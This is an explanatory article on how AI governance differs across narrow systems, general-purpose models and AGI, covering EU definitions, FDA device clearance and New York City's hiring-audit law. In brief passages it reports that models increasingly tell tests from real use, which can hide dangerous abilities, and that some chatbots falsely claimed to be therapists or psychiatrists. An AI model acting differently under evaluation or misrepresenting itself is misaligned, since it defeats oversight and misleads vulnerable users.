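# How AI governance differs for narrow systems, general-purpose models and AGI

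## Three kinds of system and the means of governing them

AI governance shapes how people develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Its means include laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies, and the agencies and courts that apply them. Before 2022 the field dealt mostly with software that does one job, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that year, turned lawmakers' attention to models that can draft a contract, debug a program and plan a holiday. Some lawmakers have since written bills about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work.

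A rule that suits one kind of system can be useless for another. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give the example of a New Mexico bill, HB 60. The bill defines AI broadly enough to include systems that generate text and images, yet it requires developers to disclose whose datasets they used and which "factors in the data" lay behind an output. A bank can do that for a credit score, but the requirement makes little sense for a poem from a model trained on much of the internet.

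### The three tiers

A narrow system is one that its developers build and test for a single defined task. In credit scoring, for example, the developer trains a model on records of past loans to predict a loan's outcome from the borrower's details. The developer keeps some records out of the training and later compares the model's predictions for those loans with what happened. The test has a clear target because everyone knows what the program is for. The tester can limit it to the kinds of input the program will receive in use, and a second tester with the same data should get the same result. Wang and colleagues point out that most existing ideas about auditing AI implicitly depend on these conditions. The developer and customer also tend to build a narrow system together, so both can foresee how it might hurt someone.

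A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example. ChatGPT, by contrast, is a *system*: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as several models joined to a chat window, content filters and web access. The distinction matters in European law, and the AI Act's *Recital 97* explains that lawmakers kept the two notions apart for the sake of legal certainty. Under Article 3(63) of that Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a general-purpose AI model is one that

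- "displays significant generality";
- is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider puts it on the market;
- "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications".

The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical case, not a requirement. (In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing pieces of its training data, such as words left out of a sentence, so nobody has to label the answers.) The full text, on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* page, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

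Nobody who trains a general-purpose model can list its eventual uses. One customer writes children's stories with it, another drafts legal documents, and a third screens tenants, and each use carries different risks. Testers therefore measure general abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". The customer who adapts the model knows how it will be used, but may know very little about how it was made. This division of knowledge complicates liability law, which in most cases holds makers responsible only for harms they could foresee. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone.

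AGI can be given the working definition of a system that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, which include writing, programming and analysing data but not physical work. Definitions are disputed, so there is no agreed example. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compared families of definition and found that a claim that current systems are AGI held up under only one of them. The most debated candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

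If AGI does not exist yet, regulators have no product to test, no customers to question and no accidents to study. They must then base rules on forecasts or on things that do exist, such as the companies trying to build AGI and the chips they use.

### Generality, capability and autonomy

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, capability is how well it does them, and autonomy is how far it acts without someone directing it. Ranking the tiers so that each is smarter and more dangerous than the last conflates these three separate properties.

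Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were general but rather bad at most things. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind made the same distinction in the Levels of AGI, a scheme for rating systems by performance and separately classing them as narrow or general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is a "Virtuoso" narrow system under this scheme, which means it performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chatbots of the time were general but only "Emerging", roughly level with an unskilled person.

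Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, add autonomy, using a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. They also grade efficacy, meaning how directly a system can change the world around it. Higher numbers mean more autonomy or efficacy.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 1 |
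| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The Waymo car can only drive, yet it acts with less supervision than either chatbot and can kill a pedestrian. A government that regulated strictly by generality would therefore worry most about the wrong system, at least on the road. The grades are the two researchers' own judgements about products that are now old, but the ordering is hard to dispute.

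Most accounts of AGI require both generality and capability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system on ten faculties, including memory, attention, learning and social cognition, and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. High scores on nine faculties would not make up for a serious weakness in the tenth, because such a system would probably fail at some real tasks that most people manage. The ten faculties do not include autonomy or propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks, although the researchers consider propensities critical for governance.

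Generality also comes in degrees, so the border between narrow and general-purpose systems is blurry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves out self-driving cars because they are narrow systems. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many problems. By everyday standards, though, AlphaFold 3 is narrow, since it is of no use outside molecular biology.

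### The instruments

Governments have a fairly small stock of instruments for dealing with all this, most of them much older than AI.

- Approval before sale: a regulator examines the evidence about a product and decides whether the maker may sell it.
- Audit: someone inside the organisation, or an independent third party, reviews whether it or its system meets a given standard.
- Disclosure: a company must publish certain facts about a system, or hand them to a government or to the people it affects.
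- Incident reporting: companies document and share cases in which a system failed or someone misused it.
- Liability: people who suffer harm can sue those responsible for compensation.
- Licensing: a company needs the state's permission to carry on an activity, and can lose it.
- Emergency orders: a government tells a company to stop or restrict something at once, without the usual procedure.
- Export controls: a government restricts which foreign buyers may receive chips, software or models.
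- Bans: the law forbids people to build or use a kind of system, either permanently or until some condition is met.
- Treaties: states promise one another to keep to common limits, ideally with some way of checking.

The choice between them depends largely on timing. Liability compensates people after the harm, which may be enough for a wrongly refused loan but not for a catastrophe. This is the usual argument for licences and bans. Much of what companies do about the risks of general-purpose models has been voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. They found that only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law.

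### What a rule attaches to

The same governance instrument can work quite differently depending on its target. The four main targets are uses, models, companies and computing hardware.

A rule about a use applies regardless of the technology. A prohibition on discrimination in lending covers a loan officer, a credit-scoring program and a chatbot used for the same work. Wang and colleagues favour regulating uses in nearly all cases, partly because developers cannot escape such rules by switching technique. They cite European legislation on genetically modified organisms, which targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and got crops with the traits they wanted outside the rules, possibly at equal or greater risk. The drawback of waiting for a use is that the damage may already be done, and a later penalty is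 little help if someone has made a biological weapon.

Rules about models apply earlier, to the component that many later products share, but it is hard to find a property of a model that tracks danger. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is easy to measure, so some laws use it as a threshold. But Wang and colleagues note that such a threshold can miss a misinformation bot trained with little compute and catch a harmless climate model. They would accept technical triggers only as a last resort, when rules about uses are unworkable for the risk in question, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the rule's benefits exceed its harms. Some catastrophic risks might well meet these conditions, so these critics disagree less with supporters of model-level rules than it first appears.

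A rule can also apply to a company, for instance to any developer that spends more than a certain sum on AI. This is feasible because so few developers would be covered, since building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Unlike a rule about sales, a rule about the company can cover a developer's internal use of a model, including before release. Outsiders know especially little about models used this way. However, a spending threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

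Hardware is the most physical target for governance. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months, and an inspector can count chips. But numerical thresholds in a law can become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially defined as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, classes this episode as "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers regulate a proxy for the thing they care about and the proxy gradually stops matching it. Controls on AI chips are vulnerable to a similar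 problem. Developers can now train a small model cheaply on a larger one's outputs, or spread training over several sites, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that many projects depend less on big central data centres than they used to.

Rules as different as a medical approval and a treaty can be compared by asking what triggers the rule, what the developer or user must show, who checks, and what happens on failure.

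The second question has the most uneven answers. For credit scoring, a developer can show accuracy on loans not used in training. For a general-purpose model, it can show benchmark scores, but these often overstate how useful a model is in practice. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. For AGI, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) acknowledges that there is no generally accepted test. The developer, an auditor or a state agency may do the checking. Failure can lead to a fine or a forced withdrawal from the market, though under a voluntary framework the only consequence may be embarrassment.

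### Where AI stood in December 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still defined AGI as "hypothetical". They also listed tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including household work by robots and mathematics that needs novel insight. The mathematics example was out of date by November, when AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer verified the proof. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), proofs separating major classes of algebraic computation appeared within the same ten days. Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

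By then, people had been arguing for two months over whether AGI had arrived. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

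Its results on ARC-AGI-3 matter more for rule-making. The test requires a system to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The same model's score thus depended heavily on the surrounding software, which supports the view of Burnell and colleagues that testers should evaluate the whole system and not the model alone. This is also a problem for any law that regulates the model rather than the whole system. ARC Prize, which ran the test, warns that even a full score does not prove AGI.

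Researchers who have thought about AGI for decades do not agree either. Ben Goertzel, whose book helped to establish the term, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. Huang and Brockman did not define AGI or give a test for it.

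## Medical software: approval for a stated use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and it counts some software as a device. Almost all the AI it has authorised is narrow. A typical product only sorts CT scans so that radiologists see the urgent ones first. The FDA's device rules are therefore the clearest working example of approval before sale.

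The FDA's public list included 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The earliest entries date from 1995, and 1,230 are for radiology. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA finds entries by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA itself cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

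### From intended use to recall

The process begins with the intended use, the maker's statement of what the product is for and which patients it is for. American law also defines a device largely by its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease, so a company that claims no medical purpose for its software can often avoid the rules.

UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, shows how specific a stated use can be. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the app is for adults diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the blood glucose target. Patients type or speak their readings into the app, which works out their insulin instructions from the plan.

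The FDA then assigns the device to class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) or class III (high risk). UpDoc is in class II, under a regulation written for calculators that predict lung function, which gives some idea of how far the FDA stretches old categories to fit new software.

The maker's route to market depends on the risk and on whether anything similar is already on sale:

- **510(k) clearance:** the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.
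- **De Novo:** this is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate.
- **Premarket approval:** the maker of a high-risk device must provide clinical evidence that it is safe and effective, which often means running trials.

By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Strictly speaking, only premarket approval is an "approval", and "authorisation" covers all three.

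The evidence a 510(k) requires can be modest. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing system with the same intended use. The FDA's summary lists UpDoc's clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company submitted software documentation, a risk analysis and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. That seems defensible for an app that does arithmetic to a doctor's specification. Other makers submit more evidence through the same route. When the FDA cleared SmartAdjust, the first technology to automate insulin dosing for type 2 diabetes, FDA officials cited a study in which patients' blood sugar control improved.

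The label then lists the limits for users. UpDoc is available only on prescription, and patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it. Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report serious problems to the FDA, and doctors and patients may also report them. A serious enough fault leads to a recall, in which the manufacturer takes the product back or corrects it, sometimes with just a software update.

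### Why the population matters

Suppose a company sells a screening tool that flags 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). Doctors use it on 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill. The tool flags 90 of the 100 ill people and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, about 8%, are ill.

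In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. The result changes a great deal if doctors use the same tool in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill.

| Per 10,000 people tested | General public, 1% ill | Specialist clinic, 20% ill |
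|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 990 | 800 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8% | 69% |

A company could test its tool in the clinic, report accurate figures, and then sell it for mass screening, where eleven of every twelve alarms would be false. Sensitivity would probably fall as well, since early disease tends to be harder to detect than the advanced cases that reach a specialist. A regulator therefore has to approve a tool for a particular job in a particular population, rather than as "90% accurate" in general, and the test has to use people like those who will receive it.

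### Changing a device after clearance

AI developers keep improving their models, but the FDA clears a particular version. Normally a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. A maker can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will require. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. FDA officials told UpDoc in its clearance letter that later changes that fit the plan need no new submission, but that a major change in intended use does. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

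UpDoc's plan allows a fairly wide range of changes. The company may raise the maximum insulin dose that a clinician can set, add newly approved insulins, translate the app into Spanish or Mandarin, take readings from new sources and add dosing features such as carbohydrate counting. To make these changes, it must pass every automated test, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. The dosing logic must also stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

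Change control plans carry some risk. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* found that software changes contribute substantially to recalls of AI devices, and a plan removes the regulator's review when those changes are made. But under a plan, the maker commits to a pass mark before it knows the results. Without a plan, the maker might put off a useful fix to avoid another submission.

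### How good the evidence is

Few AI medical devices have been tested to see whether they make patients healthier. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Three had a study that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions to hospital. A tool can find blood clots accurately and still not help patients, for instance if doctors would have found the same clots an hour later and the delay would have done no harm.

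Recalls are another indicator of quality. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research had reported for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

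A later study casts some doubt on this last result. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which makers recalled 43, or 4.8%.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

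The raw threefold gap in recall rates shrank once the researchers accounted for other differences between devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The 95% ranges, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, overlap almost entirely. Whether the product included hardware mattered much more. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

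Both studies are observational, so neither can show that clinical testing prevents recalls. Careful companies may be more likely both to run a study and to build a good product. A low recall rate is only mildly reassuring, because a fault leads to a recall only if someone notices it, and a doctor who relies on software to spot tumours may not notice the ones it misses. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective evaluation, or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Given how little follow-up evidence exists, a lapsing clearance seems a reasonable compromise.

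Ren and colleagues also found that the most common problem among the 43 recalled devices, reported for 12 of them, was people using them in ways the maker did not expect. Specifying an intended use therefore works only to the extent that users stick to it, which is a much bigger problem for software that will answer any question.

### Devices built on language models

Earlier medical AI is generally reproducible, as FDA staff noted in a background paper on generative AI, even when nobody can fully explain it. A language model can take open-ended questions, do several jobs and give different answers to the same question. MedTech Dive reports that this makes it harder to establish the boundaries of a device's intended use, or to notice when its performance declines. The screening calculation above needs one disease, one population and a known right answer, and a chatbot may have none of these.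 (General-purpose models cause the same trouble for testers outside medicine.)

It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised a device based on a language model. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc announced in June 2026 that its app was the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models. But a government spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, and Mesko's September count also includes none.

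The disagreement seems to be about what the language model does. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, UpDoc's model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the doses. The FDA's decision summary does not contain the words "language model". The FDA appears to have cleared a product containing a language model, but not yet authorised one that relies on such a model for medical judgement. Doctors and patients could not learn from the public list that the product contains a language model. In 2025 FDA officials said they would explore ways to tag devices that do.

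More ambitious products are coming. The FDA has given several tools that draft radiology reports "breakthrough" status, which offers faster and closer contact with reviewers but is not authorisation. One of these tools belongs to Harrison.ai, which announced the decision in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts some companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

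### The FDA's 2026 proposals

The FDA's outside advisers on digital health discussed generative AI in November 2024 and digital mental health devices in November 2025. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From The Digital Health Advisory Committee On AI Considerations* reports that experts at the second meeting wanted the FDA to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from those patients use under a clinician's care. They also asked for a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products.

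In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper with 26 questions. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. In October the agency put AI on its list of guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Covington warns that formal policy could still be years away. (The European Union has been slow too, and has delayed its deadlines for AI in regulated products.)

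The FDA's discussion paper would grade each function of a device on two scales, how independently it acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives the paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. A line telling the user to consult a doctor would not lower the grade. Covington points out that the paper does not explain how the two scales relate to the existing classes I to III, or how much evidence each combination of grades would require.

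Since nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. The maker would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not on the underlying model alone. These would test, for example, whether the device recognises an emergency, flags uncertainty, stays within its scope and works equally well for people with different accents. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as by running the device silently alongside normal care or using actors as patients. For some devices, it would run a prospective study.

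This keeps the idea of a stated use but tests a sample of many tasks instead of just one. How well it would work depends on whether good benchmark scores predict good care, and there is little evidence yet that they do. In the United States, individual states license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question the FDA's authority over devices capable of a doctor's duties.

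The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this approach, strongly favours it, arguing that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one population, while monitoring catches failures that no one could have predicted. The argument has some merit, especially when a device depends on another company's language model and that company can change it without warning.

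The case against relaxing premarket demands is that monitoring is currently weak. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors do not always keep their products working well. The discussion paper also does not address whether the FDA's existing legal powers would cover the monitoring it describes. If the agency relaxed its premarket demands before it had the power to enforce monitoring, patients would bear the risk in the meantime.

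Device makers also need information that only the model's developer has. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the developer would confidentially describe the model's training data, known failures in healthcare and planned updates. But developers have limited incentive to disclose this information, as the paper acknowledges. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers, rather than hospitals and doctors, responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

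### Should general chatbots count as devices?

The FDA does not currently oversee general chatbots, so none of this applies when a user asks ChatGPT or Claude about a rash. The discussion paper also does not settle which functions count as devices, which Covington calls the threshold question for many developers.

The main argument for including chatbots is that people use them for medical purposes whatever the maker intends. According to Steptoe, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. The following month, William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the FDA's advisers that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Agnew also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health. The patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots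 and AI companions, however companies market them.

The present rule also has a perverse effect because it depends on a product's stated purpose. UpDoc limited its app to one disease, put a doctor in charge and kept the language model out of dosing decisions, and so it had to go through the FDA. A general chatbot can discuss insulin with anyone without those precautions or FDA clearance. Developers therefore have good reason to avoid regulated uses. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to functions such as administration.

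Business groups want the FDA to keep to the legal definition of a "device". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-scale grid but argues that the term should not include software outside the statute. It warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. Such delays would hurt people who cannot easily see a doctor, because without a chatbot they may get no advice at all.

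The stronger objection to classing a general chatbot as a medical device is practical. The chatbot has no stated population, so a reviewer could not fill in the first line of the screening table. Its developer could not write a useful change control plan either, because one update might alter its answers to every medical question. Classing the whole product as a device would force the FDA either to block it or to approve it without meaningful testing.

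Regulating particular functions looks more promising. The FDA could, for example, require any chatbot that tells users whether to seek emergency care to pass tests on that task, without regulating the recipes and poetry it writes. The boundary would be imperfect because the same model produces all of these answers, but a developer can at least measure how its product responds to users who report chest pain.

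For now, other institutions are dealing with the harms. Steptoe reports that a San Francisco court is handling about a dozen product-liability cases over ChatGPT's role in suicides and other mental-health harms. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to hand over information. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number.

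## Hiring software: audits and the European rules for high-risk uses

A program that ranks job applicants, unlike a diabetes app, can go on sale in the United States without a regulator's approval. Employers use such programs to filter résumés, score tests and choose whom to interview. The main worry is discrimination, because a model trained on a company's past hiring decisions may learn the prejudices behind them. Applicants seldom find out that software rejected them, let alone why.

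New York City requires employers that use hiring software to have it independently audited every year and to publish a summary. The EU's AI Act places most duties on the software's developer, but these do not apply until December 2027, so only New York City's approach has a track record.

### What New York requires

New York's council passed its law in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to any "automated employment decision tool". This means software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, which an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's later rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer does one of the following:

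- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Two companies can therefore run the same program on similar applicants and have different legal duties. The law does not cover a company that gives equal weight to the program's score and an interview. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it also does not cover a company that only searches a résumé bank for people to approach, because those people have not applied for a job.

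An employer that uses a covered tool must make sure an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the company's careers page is enough. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The vendor has no duties under the law, even though it usually knows far more about the software than its customers do.

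### The impact ratio

The audit centres on one statistic:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule" of American employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. This is only a rule of thumb, and an employer can break discrimination law with a ratio above 0.8 or comply with one below it.

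When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, but men have 16 of the 20 highest scores. The official ratio is 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the women's ratio is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25.

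Auditors calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, since a tool might treat women and Black applicants reasonably well overall and still reject most Black women. But some of the combined groups are tiny, so their ratios can be very noisy. In the city's worked example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, including this one. The law does not require auditors to examine age or disability.

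Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad result. A company could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating it, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

### Why so few audits appeared

Few employers have published an audit or a notice. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each as a keen job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

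These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software. Others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply for jobs. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

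The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt. The three-part test makes this almost inevitable because it depends on how much weight managers give a score, which nobody outside the company can see. Employers do not have to record or defend their decision that a tool is exempt.

Employers also have good reason to reach that decision. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and no federal rule protects employers that disclose such results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not disclosing at $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. In practice, employers seem not to have been fined. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) reported in *Auditing the Audits* that they knew of no enforcement action.

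Applicants could not make up for this. The students who found no notice had clicked through 17 pages on average. An applicant who finds one may ask for an alternative to the software, but the employer has to provide it only if another law requires it, for instance because the applicant has a disability.

### What the published audits are worth

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies had audits they could find. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's nine out of 386, because it counts audits with at least one low ratio, while the earlier figure counts individual ratios. An audit that reports a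 dozen or more ratios has many chances to include a low one, especially when some groups are small.

Missing data are a bigger problem. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. If *x* applicants are missing, the researchers reason, a group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

selected ÷ (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*).

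Suppose an audit records that a tool selected 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.9, and that 20 more applicants did not give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.08. When missing applicants are treated this way, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document meant to reassure applicants.

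Some audits use little or no data from the employer that posts them. Several companies can pool their data, and a company using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' results. When there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data", for which the city has set no requirements. In at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit could not reveal anything about the tool, because random scores favour no one.

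### Enforcement since the Comptroller's report

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department could have consulted technical experts in another city office when deciding whether companies had broken the law, but did not.

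The department depended on complaints to find violations, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that very few arrived. The misrouted calls explain part of this. Applicants also have to know that an employer used a tool before they can complain about it, and better phone routing will not help those who were never given notice.

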